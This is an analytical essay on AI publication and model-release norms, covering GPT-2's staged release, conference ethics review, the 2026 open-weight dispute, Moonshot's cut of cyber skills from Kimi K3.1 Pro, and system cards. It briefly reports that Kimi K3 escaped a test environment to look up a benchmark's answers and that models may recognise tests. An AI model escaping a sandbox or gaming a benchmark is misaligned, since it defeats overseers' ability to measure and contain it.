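Machine learning already had a norm of open publication. Researchers expected one another to publish their methods quickly and to post code and trained models online, so that others could check the results and build on them. Crootof (2019) writes in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that early leaders of the field created this norm deliberately. Anyone who wanted researchers to withhold dangerous work had to persuade them to break it.

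### The GPT-2 experiment

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. It published a technical paper and the smallest of the model's four versions, but withheld the other three, the training data and the training code. It feared people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the partial release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right, and that some other researchers could reproduce the model.

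In May, OpenAI turned the experiment into a staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the gaps between stages gave OpenAI time to study the risks and everyone else time to adapt.

| 2019 | OpenAI | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| February | Releases the version with 124 million parameters | |
| May | Releases 355 million; offers the larger versions to selected partners | A team announces Grover, a similar model for generating fake news, but withholds its largest versions |
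| June | | A student announces a copy of GPT-2, then decides not to release it |
| August | Releases 774 million | Two students at Brown University release a copy of the largest version |
| September | | Salesforce releases a slightly larger model; Grover's makers release their largest version |
| November | Releases 1.5 billion | |

In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, Shevlane reconstructs the reasoning behind the decision. A senior OpenAI employee said it was partly symbolic, because progress was fast and publication norms wouldn't be ready for high stakes unless they started to change while the stakes were low. OpenAI also wanted to act first, because Google researchers had just described generating realistic articles as an exciting application of their own work.

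The student in the table was Connor Leahy, of the Technical University of Munich. He spent about 200 hours on his copy of GPT-2, using free computing from Google that he valued at around $43,000, and announced that he would release it unless someone changed his mind. OpenAI's head of policy and some of GPT-2's creators spoke to him the next day. They told him more about possible misuse, but he still leaned towards release.

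Leahy changed his mind after a call with a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. The researcher thought that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that the field needed a norm of caution before anyone built something dangerous. Leahy didn't want to be remembered as the first person to break that norm. His copy turned out much worse than the original, so his restraint mattered mainly as an example.

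The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their copy to show that the delay was futile. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, but Gokaslan thought most of it was wasted and that a patient person could have made the copy for less than $10,000. Earlier that month, OpenAI had reported that nobody had yet released a model of that size, and had concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible".

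### Did a norm form?

A weak norm governed what AI researchers published for a few months. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, but it followed OpenAI's release schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the matter. This is the best evidence of a norm, because the company held back a model it was otherwise willing to release. Hugging Face, which then made a chatbot, also waited, partly because it had borrowed so much from GPT-2 that going first seemed unfair. NVIDIA, which sells chips for training models, published the code for a model more than five times as large as GPT-2 but withheld the weights. An OpenAI employee attributed this to fear of bad publicity, which is a kind of sanction.

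Shevlane reports that Google, Microsoft and Facebook each quietly withheld some models over the following year because of the risks. Facebook withheld a poker program that could have helped people cheat online.

But the people who broke the norm seem to have faced no penalty. Critics were harder on OpenAI for withholding the model. Crootof reports that some accused it of fearmongering to get attention, and others suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". Bookers in stand-up comedy can turn a joke thief away, but the intermediary here, Google, gave the norm-breakers free computing. Leahy, the Brown students, Grover's makers and Salesforce all trained their models on its cloud computing service. According to Gokaslan, Google helped because it wanted researchers to write papers and code that relied on its chips. It asked the Brown students only to release their model without much fuss.

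Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious user could have downloaded a comparable model. That delay was valuable only if GPT-2 was dangerous, and the evidence suggests it was not very dangerous. In November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, although one group of partners had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. Another group found that people gave the largest version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest.

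OpenAI acknowledged that it could not detect every threat, and skilled criminals or governments may have used the model unnoticed. But by then a comparable model had been public for more than two months. If the delay had been preventing a surge of fake news, some of it should have appeared in that time.

A practical obstacle is that labs usually keep their results private until they publish. OpenAI therefore didn't know before announcing GPT-2 how soon others would have something similar, and afterwards it mostly failed to find out how far the replications had got. Solaiman and colleagues recommend better communication between labs, because the effect of one lab's decision to publish often depends on what the others decide. But rival companies have a reason not to reveal what they are about to finish.

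### The quarrel over "responsible disclosure"

OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure" came from computer security, where it means coordinated vulnerability disclosure. EFF rejected the comparison the same month. It said that OpenAI had no vendor to notify and no patch to wait for, because the weakness was in society, and people would have to learn to cope with convincing machine-written text. EFF also objected that OpenAI had set no date for a full release, and argued that waiting would increase the danger because powerful institutions would reproduce the work while the public remained uninformed.

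OpenAI dealt with the complaint about timing by releasing the largest version nine months later. The lack of a vendor to warn was harder to solve. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and other organisations, later faced the same problem with realistic fake video. Such video exploits a weakness in human eyesight, so it was unclear whom a researcher should warn.

The closest thing to a patch for GPT-2 was a program that detects machine-written text. OpenAI built one that caught about 95% of the largest version's output, which it considered too low to rely on alone. Withholding the model made it harder for everyone else to build detectors. In MIT Technology Review, Cohen argued that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than replication. Grover's lead author, Rowan Zellers, agreed that slowing this research was the greater danger. He gave his largest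 model to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names on Google.

Opponents of the delay also drew analogies to computer security. Salesforce's chief scientist argued that researchers need access to text generators to guard against them, just as security researchers need access to attack tools. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against applying such lessons to AI without checking that they hold there. They propose comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

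Publication helps attackers little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or can't use it. It most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders gain most when publication prompts more people to look for a solution, a good solution exists, and it is easy to distribute.

By these standards, publishing a software flaw is often a good idea once the vendor has had time to respond. Attackers may well find the flaw themselves, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates can deliver it. The case for publishing is weaker when a flaw is harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. The case is weaker still for research on making a new virus if nobody can develop a vaccine.

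Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security. This seems right for GPT-2, since nobody can fix the public's credulity the way developers patch software. Their conclusion is less useful for judging whether OpenAI's delay in releasing the model was worthwhile, because attackers who could train their own copy didn't need OpenAI's.

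Researchers often defend publication by arguing that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That question is sensible for people designing a norm, but less persuasive to a lab acting alone, which may give up credit for a discovery and see a competitor publish it a month later. The lab has to act as if the norm already existed, which is roughly what Leahy chose to do.

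### Advice, impact statements and a review board

In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI hosted a dinner for researchers and corporate managers. They discussed whether company labs should check papers for malicious uses before publication, but did not agree. One participant, who had recently designed a major lab's review process, left keen to explore adding such a check. The Partnership's project on publication norms led to a 2021 white paper with six recommendations for researchers, research managers, and conferences and journals, but the Partnership had no power to make any of them comply.

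Conferences have more power over researchers, whose careers depend on getting papers accepted. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious AI conferences, began asking authors to describe how their work might affect society, including any harm it might do. It also let reviewers refer papers for a separate ethical review. The table gives figures Shevlane collected from the organisers.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
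|---|---|---|
| What authors had to provide | A statement on broader impact, or a note that it did not apply | A checklist, including whether the paper discussed possible harms |
| Papers rejected on ethical grounds | 4 | 1 |
| Rejections compared with the number of accepted papers | 0.2% | 0.04% |

Authors complied with the letter of the requirement. In a study Shevlane cites, Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues found that about 90% of papers in 2020 discussed their impact instead of declaring the question irrelevant. The average statement was about seven sentences long. Many authors resented the exercise. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one said in a separate survey. An academic told Shevlane that authors stuck to uncontroversial subjects such as climate change, because a reviewer who disliked their opinions might get the paper rejected.

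Ethical review changed how authors wrote about risk more than it changed what they published. In 2021 reviewers worried about a paper on recognising people by how they play chess, because similar methods might identify people by how they write. The authors added a section presenting chess as a harmless setting for studying that risk, and NeurIPS accepted the paper. In 2020 the conference had given an award to OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. OpenAI had delayed that paper because it feared speeding up AI progress more than it helped safety.

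Shevlane argues that rejection is too severe a penalty to use often. The papers that do most to advance dangerous capabilities are often among the best, and a conference that turned them away would lose its authors. The organisers, however, described the 2021 reviews as educational. The reviews may have led some researchers to choose different projects, which counts of rejected papers wouldn't show. By 2022 several other large conferences had introduced ethical reviews or impact statements.

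In 2022, Liang and colleagues at Stanford proposed a board to review outside researchers' requests to study particular models. A researcher would submit a proposal of two or three pages to at least three reviewers, including the developer. The developer would make the final decision, but everyone could see when it overruled the board. Norms would emerge gradually from these decisions, much as judges build up case law.

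No developer had to join, and one that ignored the board would have risked only embarrassment. Eight months later, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) still described norms on model release as "in flux". The following month, Solaiman found that staged releases had no standard timetable. Neither the Partnership's advice nor the Stanford proposal had settled release norms by then.

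### Secrecy that pays

Withholding GPT-2 brought OpenAI publicity and a good deal of criticism. In 2020, OpenAI also withheld GPT-3, but this time it gained a product by selling access to the model through an API. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* counts this as the second time that OpenAI broke the field's existing norms on release.

Other companies also became less open. Liang and colleagues noted that by May 2022 Google and DeepMind had published papers about their largest models but had not released the models. At about the same time, Shevlane observed that many company labs were withholding large language models without saying why, and wondered whether a norm against sharing them was forming.

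Safety concerns may have motivated the secrecy, but companies protecting trade secrets would have behaved the same way. In 2019, EFF worried that OpenAI's example would lead private labs to consider such secrecy acceptable. A lab can exaggerate a danger to justify keeping something valuable to itself, which Crootof calls the pretext problem. She proposes that labs explain what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that other researchers can criticise weak excuses, but this can't work if a lab gives no reasons.

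A norm of restraint would produce different evidence than commercial interest would. Under such a norm, researchers might still favour openness in general but think they should withhold dangerous work.

| Research result | What the norm would lead a lab to do | What commercial interest would lead it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and commercially valuable | Withhold | Withhold |
| Dangerous, with little commercial value | Withhold | Publish for the credit |
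| Harmless and commercially valuable | Publish | Withhold |
| Harmless, with little commercial value | Publish | Publish for the credit |

Only the two middle rows help distinguish the explanations. A method for training a better model is usually in a row marked commercially valuable, so a company's silence about it doesn't prove there is a norm. This is a bigger problem in 2026 than in 2019 because most leading developers now make money by selling access to their models. The withheld cryptographic methods are somewhat better evidence, since Anthropic and OpenAI probably gave up scientific credit by not publishing them.

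Commercial interest can also favour publication. NVIDIA's code made it easier for others to train large models on NVIDIA's chips, and Google had a similar reason to support copies of GPT-2. Companies that keep dangerous research secret only for profit will publish it when that is more profitable.

Company labs can enforce restraint on their own staff because they review papers before publication and can block them. A doctoral student told Shevlane that a company paying a researcher $200,000 a year can expect the researcher to follow its norms. No university has comparable control over its researchers.

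A company that can use internal review to block the publication of dangerous methods can also use it to suppress embarrassing research, including research that discloses dangers. In 2020 Google's internal reviewers asked one of its researchers, Timnit Gebru, to hold back a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not meet its academic standards, but many outsiders suspected that it wanted to stifle the discussion. Gebru left the company over the dispute.

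Companies that keep their methods secret for profit may still keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. Shevlane tentatively suggests that AI development might be easier to control if companies kept their methods as trade secrets and academics focused on understanding the resulting systems. But this would depend on governments regulating the companies, and Shevlane acknowledges that companies and governments may not deserve the trust this requires.

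### Publication and the seven conditions

A norm of withholding dangerous research does badly on most of the conditions.

| Condition | How restraint in publishing fares |
|---|---|
| Few members, who keep dealing with each other | Not met across the field: nearly 500 organisations had papers at one 2020 conference. Closer to being met among the largest labs |
| Visible breaches | Met when someone publishes, but a false safety excuse for secrecy is hard to expose |
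| Control of something members want | Partly met: conferences control prestige and employers control jobs, but conferences rarely use their power |
| Bystanders who punish | Not met in 2019, when critics attacked OpenAI and Google helped the replicators |
| A small gain from each breach | Not met: a striking paper can advance a career, and code can sell chips |
| Everyone able to do the act belongs | Not met for GPT-2, which students could copy |
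| Agreement on the rule | Not met: many researchers think that openness is safer |

The older norm of openness had advantages over its rival, because researchers broadly agreed on it and rewarded one another with citations and reputation for following it. It still did not stop OpenAI from selling access to GPT-3 instead of releasing the model. Colleagues' disapproval mattered little compared with the prospect of a new business, which is broadly consistent with the formula for repeated games.

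The sixth condition has become easier to meet as models have grown. GPT-3 took far more computing to train than GPT-2, so fewer people could copy it. But Shevlane expects any such advantage to be temporary. Other labs can start trying to reproduce a result as soon as they hear of it, and a published paper gives them a head start.

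## Can norms govern the release of open-weight models?

Publishing a model's weights gives other labs the model itself, whereas a paper only gives them a head start on building one. Nobody can recall the copies, so a norm against releasing dangerous weights has to hold every time. Comedy and cooking also rely on informal norms, but they can survive an occasional stolen joke or recipe.

### One release is enough

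Suppose ten developers have each trained a model with the same dangerous capability, and each independently has a 95% chance of withholding its weights. That would be good compliance for most norms, but the chance that all ten withhold their weights is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

| Chance that each developer holds back | All of 5 do | All of 10 do | All of 20 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
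| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% |

For a 95% chance that none of the ten developers releases its model, each would have to be 99.5% likely to hold back. They also have to decide again with every new model. Even if each is 99% likely to hold back each time, the chance that none of the ten releases a model in four such decisions is only about 67%.

The table assumes that developers decide independently, which is a strong assumption. Developers that fear the same government, or believe the same test results, will tend to decide alike, and then all ten hold back more often than the table shows. But a company that releases its weights while its rivals hold theirs back gets all the users, so restraint by some developers could tempt others to release. If each developer has a 0.95 probability of holding back, the chance that all ten do so could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending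 on how their decisions are linked. At 0.99, the range is 90% to 99%.

### Two opposite duties

Many AI researchers and programmers consider openness a duty inherited from science and open-source software. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026, argues for openness. More than 200 companies and other organisations signed it, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon and the French developer Mistral.

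The signatories argue that open weights let small companies and universities build on an advanced model without training one or paying the leading developers' prices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provides some evidence for this, reporting that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a general index, at 60% of the price. Researchers also benefit because they can study and modify open models more freely. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

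On security, the letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. The signatories add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because modified copies are hard to trace and the developer can't control them.

Others, including many safety researchers, regard the release of dangerous weights as a breach of duty. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter three days later. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and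 distributing a defence would take years at best.

Recent tests show that open models can do some of what the second group fears. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, shortly before its developer was due to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was well behind the leading American models on cyber tasks, but that its safeguards did not stop attempts at misuse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for sums of around $1,000, before users had received the fixes.

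Neither result shows how much harm open release adds. An attacker might have got similar help from a closed model, although its developer could have shut down the attacker's account. The benefit to defenders is just as hard to measure, because nobody counts the attacks an open model helped prevent.

Both groups want decisions about release to rest on evidence. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and Amodei wants developers to test for dangers before release. They disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for a product that a company can withdraw, but much harder to defend when the harm might be a pandemic. But a developer can never prove that a model is harmless, so a rule requiring proof would amount to a ban.

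Researchers disagreed about responsibility for misuse even when the stakes were lower. Solaiman cites a survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers thought professionals should be responsible for misuse of a system they had released. If the other half don't hold themselves responsible, they have little reason to punish a colleague whose model is misused.

### From LLaMA to gpt-oss

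In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, somebody had posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Solaiman had already pointed out this weakness in restricted releases of weights, where each approved user is one more person who must refrain from sharing them.

After the leak, Meta loosened access to its weights. It let almost anyone download the leaked model's successor, Llama 2, which *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates to July 2023. Within five months, Meta had dropped whatever norm the application process expressed.

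OpenAI took more care before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In July it postponed the release for the second time in four weeks. Particle News reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted more time to review high-risk areas before an irreversible release. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released a competing open model the same week. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's eventual release as a strategic response to competition, so the delay probably put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage.

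OpenAI's model card describes how the company tried to find the worst that an attacker could do with the larger model. It used its own training methods to make versions that were as good as possible at biological and cyber tasks. Even these versions stayed below the level that OpenAI's safety framework classes as high capability. OpenAI also found that on most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model came close to matching its model.

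OpenAI's tests were better than checking whether the released model refuses harmful requests, since users can remove refusals. They also gave other developers an example to follow. But the results favoured release, so nobody learned whether OpenAI would have cancelled the launch if the results had been alarming. OpenAI also ran the tests, chose the threshold and made the release decision itself.

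### The dispute of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which performs nearly as well as the best American models, and promised to publish the weights within two weeks. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026), Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on K3 and other advanced Chinese models at the request of American frontier labs. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that the government should create regulatory uncertainty around such models. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the investor Martin Casado objected, and Ball retracted the argument.

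Ball's retraction is a rare example of an informal sanction working quickly on someone at a leading AI company, but the norm it enforced was openness.

Axios then described OpenAI and Anthropic as united in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that "advances in Chinese open-weight models are not an argument against openness". The company favoured access to open models within a national framework, but hadn't explained how the framework would work. OpenAI later signed the open letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout, although Amodei wrote that his company had never advocated a ban.

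"United" is therefore an exaggeration. Neither company publicly asked for a ban, and their positions differed by the end of the month. Those public positions are hard to reconcile with the report that frontier labs had requested a ban.

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, was among the critics who warned of regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep competitors out. The charge resembles Strandburg's suspicion that comedians' norms limit competition. Under a norm against releasing powerful weights, a company that sells access to its own model and would never release it gives up very little, while a challenger that relies on open releases to win users gives up a great deal. Anthropic's support for restraint is therefore weak evidence that the norm could bind companies that would lose by following it.

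But the companies on the other side have interests too. NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on, and companies such as Replit, which builds services on other developers' models, want cheap alternatives (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) calls the discussion extremely opportunistic and thinks everyone involved has sometimes kept it shallow on purpose.

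Whether a proposed rule would also constrain its supporters is a more useful test than their motives. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, including Anthropic's. Large companies can afford tests more easily than small ones, but he also endorses exempting less capable models from startups and universities. His proposal doesn't look like simple protectionism. But it relies on law, which suggests he doesn't expect a norm to be enough.

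### Moonshot trims its own model

On 23 October Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3. The company had removed cyberattack material from both the training data and the practice tasks on which the model learns by trial and error. Its stated reason, quoted in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026), was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The weights became public on 4 November.

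Moonshot tested the effect of these cuts by comparing the model with a version trained without them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results on the company's in-house test of attacks on real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
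| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Moonshot still released a much better hacking tool than its last one. Someone with suitable training data could probably restore some of the missing skill through fine-tuning, although that takes more work than switching off a filter.

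K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's model on this test, but would have beaten it without the cuts. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro also remains behind the best closed models. OpenAI made a similar comparison in 2025, when it asked whether gpt-oss would advance what open models could do in biology. Both companies tried not to be the first to make a dangerous capability downloadable.

Competitors can fairly easily accept a rule against going first, because it never requires them to stay behind for long. For the same reason, it protects the public only temporarily. If the benchmark is the best closed model, the limit rises each time a closed developer makes progress. If it is the best open model, one careless release raises the limit for everyone else.

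Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, finds Moonshot's frank account of the cuts unusual for a model launch. One interpretation is that a norm of restraint has spread from American developers to a Chinese one. Moonshot gave up some performance, published the evidence, and justified the decision in terms that OpenAI might have used.

The other interpretation is political pressure. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned NVIDIA chips, while officials considered the ban on K3. Constantin recounts that K3 attracted scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. On 16 October, a week before the launch, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Baptista reports that the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and would restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities.

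The draft probably did not prompt the cuts, since a week is too short to retrain a model of this size, but Moonshot may have anticipated it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the authorities and major technology companies had been discussing limits on foreign access to advanced models since at least July. The proposals also include simplified licensing for open-source exports, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* celebrated K3's planned open release. A Chinese developer that wants to please its government therefore has reason to keep releasing weights but remove capabilities that look like weapons.

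Political pressure seems the more likely motive, although the rule may well have come from other developers. The evidence for a norm would be stronger if DeepSeek adopted the same limit without a government asking, or if other open developers criticised DeepSeek for its higher score. Moonshot published that score, which could be a mild rebuke or just an ordinary comparison with a competitor.

### How long can restraint matter?

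If closed developers hold back a dangerous model but open developers do not, the public is protected until an open model catches up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows each day until a better open model appears.

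Most other estimates of the lag are longer. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index, and Mozilla compares the length of tasks that models can complete. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's figures for cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
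|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Clark, for the UK institute | Narrow cyber skills, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Clark, for the UK institute | Narrow cyber skills, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
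| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private test results suggests that open models look better on questions their developers could have prepared for, so the general indexes may understate the lag. An attacker's task is more like a private test, so the cyber and private figures are probably the better guide to danger. Clark adds that the cyber lag is somewhat longer on tasks with many steps. Raschka notes that closed labs may have reached these scores privately before they released anything, which would also make the real lag longer than the measured one.

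A lag of three to ten months is too short for a society to adapt to a permanent new danger, but it is longer than the 30 days in which Anthropic will soon expect maintainers to repair severe flaws. Restraint can give defenders time to use the best closed models, including those that developers offer only to selected users, before attackers can run similar models themselves. In biology, where Amodei expects a defence to take years, the same delay would achieve much less.

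If only some open developers held back, the public would gain less time. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every Chinese developer had held back and no American one had, the public would have gained roughly those three months. Amazon and Mistral both signed the July letter, which acknowledges that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. Their answer to that risk was openness and more testing by outsiders, and they did not promise to withhold any model.

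### Open weights and the seven conditions

A norm against releasing dangerous weights does well on visibility and poorly on almost everything else.

| Condition | How restraint in releasing weights fares |
|---|---|
| Few members, who keep dealing with each other | Partly met: few companies can train a leading open model, but they work in rival countries |
| Visible breaches | Met for the release itself, though a leaker can stay anonymous and outsiders may not learn of the danger until later |
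| Control of something members want | Barely met among developers: governments control chips and markets, and hosting sites control distribution |
| Bystanders who punish | Not met: in July 2026 the visible peer pressure favoured openness |
| A small gain from each breach | Not met: an open release can win users from richer competitors |
| Everyone able to do the act belongs | Not met: one developer, leaker or thief is enough |
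| Agreement on the rule | Not met for open weights in general, but closer for the most dangerous capabilities |

The sixth condition is the biggest obstacle to governing open-weight releases through norms. Doctors kept their norm on surgical procedures because nearly everyone who invented a procedure was a doctor. Companies that release open weights don't share a profession in this way, and Moonshot has little to fear from the disapproval of American safety researchers as long as it has customers and the Chinese government's approval. Training costs limit how many developers can build the newest models, but each advance in efficiency allows more developers to do so.

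Agreement is more likely on a narrow rule. The signatories of the July letter would reject a norm against open weights, and Amodei doesn't ask for one. Both could probably accept that, before releasing an open model, a developer should test it by training a version to be as harmful as possible, as OpenAI did. They could probably also accept that a developer should not be the first to make a seriously dangerous capability available to everyone. Developers could still disagree about which capabilities are that dangerous, and outsiders would need to see the test results to know whether a developer had followed the rule.

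## Do developers disclose dangerous capabilities when no law makes them?

Outsiders can't judge whether a developer has followed a rule about dangerous models unless somebody publishes what its models can do. Developers choose whether to disclose safety test results, dangerous discoveries made using a model, and incidents in which a model harmed people outside the company. They disclose test results most regularly.

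### System cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, stating what the model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. OpenAI published a much longer document with GPT-4 in March 2023 and called it a system card. Other leading developers published similar reports, and in July 2023 several of them promised the White House that they would publish one for every significant new model.

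A system card usually outlines how the company trained the model. It then reports how the model did on tests of general ability, whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, how testers got around its refusals, and what safeguards the company added.

By 2025, publishing a card was customary enough that people noticed when one was missing. No law required a public card for any of the three models in the table. The European Union's first duties for such models took effect on 2 August 2025, after all three had launched.

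| Model and launch | Card | Explanation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | A short one about three weeks later | The release was experimental | In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a safety promise |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | None of its own | It was not a frontier model | In May, OpenAI put some test results on a new web page |
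| xAI's Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | 20 August | None at launch, though an adviser said xAI had run tests for dangerous capabilities | Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI |

Google and OpenAI each told TechCrunch that its model was outside the rule, and neither claimed to be free to skip the card. People tend to excuse themselves this way when they accept that a norm exists. But each company decided for itself what counted as "experimental" or "frontier", and the public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro when Google called it an experiment.

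The reaction to Grok 4 looks most like informal enforcement. People at rival companies criticised a breach that had not harmed them, and xAI published a model card about six weeks after the launch. The criticism may have had little influence on xAI's decision, because the European duties had taken effect by then. None of the three companies withdrew its model.

Competitors can also publish results that a developer has not. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) says that on 27 August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic reported safety tests they had run on each other's public models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found GPT-4.1, which had no system card, among the more vulnerable models in simulated abuse. However, OpenAI had agreed to the tests, and outsiders can run such tests only on models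 they can use.

### Publishing a card and publishing a good one

Three groups of researchers have scored what developers disclose or how they behave. Wang and colleagues checked for public evidence that companies had kept their White House promises. A team led from Stanford University compiles the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which is based on 100 yes-or-no questions about what companies reveal. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, has outside experts grade companies for its AI Safety Index.

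| Study | Companies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 16 | OpenAI highest at 83%; average slightly above half |
| Transparency Index, December 2025 | 13 | Average 40 out of 100; IBM highest at 95; xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14 |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | 8 | C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, D or lower for the other five |

The average score on the Transparency Index was 58 in 2024 and fell in 2025. The 2025 edition had new questions and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, so the drop doesn't measure how much any one company's openness declined.

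Companies get credit for disclosure in the first two studies, so one that tested its models carefully but published little would do badly on both, while one that candidly described poor tests could do well. The AI Safety Index also grades the quality of the safety work, which probably helps explain why OpenAI scored 83% on its promises but only a C+ from the index's experts. A developer can follow the custom of publishing a card without showing that its tests would have detected a danger.

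Some developers now publish more than cards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on redactions and on unreleased models. It also lists weaknesses in its own argument, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Such candour is useful but hard to demand from other developers, because outsiders can't object when a report omits a weakness they don't know about.

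Companies do publish alarming results. On 1 September 2026, before releasing its Astra model broadly, OpenAI announced that the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity and that the company would at first limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers. But the announcement also showed customers how capable Astra was, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI as trying to reassure governments and impress investors at once. California had also required transparency reports on new frontier models since January, so the announcement is weak evidence of a norm.

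### HAWK, an easy case

Developers also have to decide what to do when a model discovers something dangerous. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which proves that a message comes from whoever holds a secret key. HAWK was a candidate in a contest held by NIST, the American standards agency, to find schemes that would resist future quantum computers. Experts had examined it for two years.

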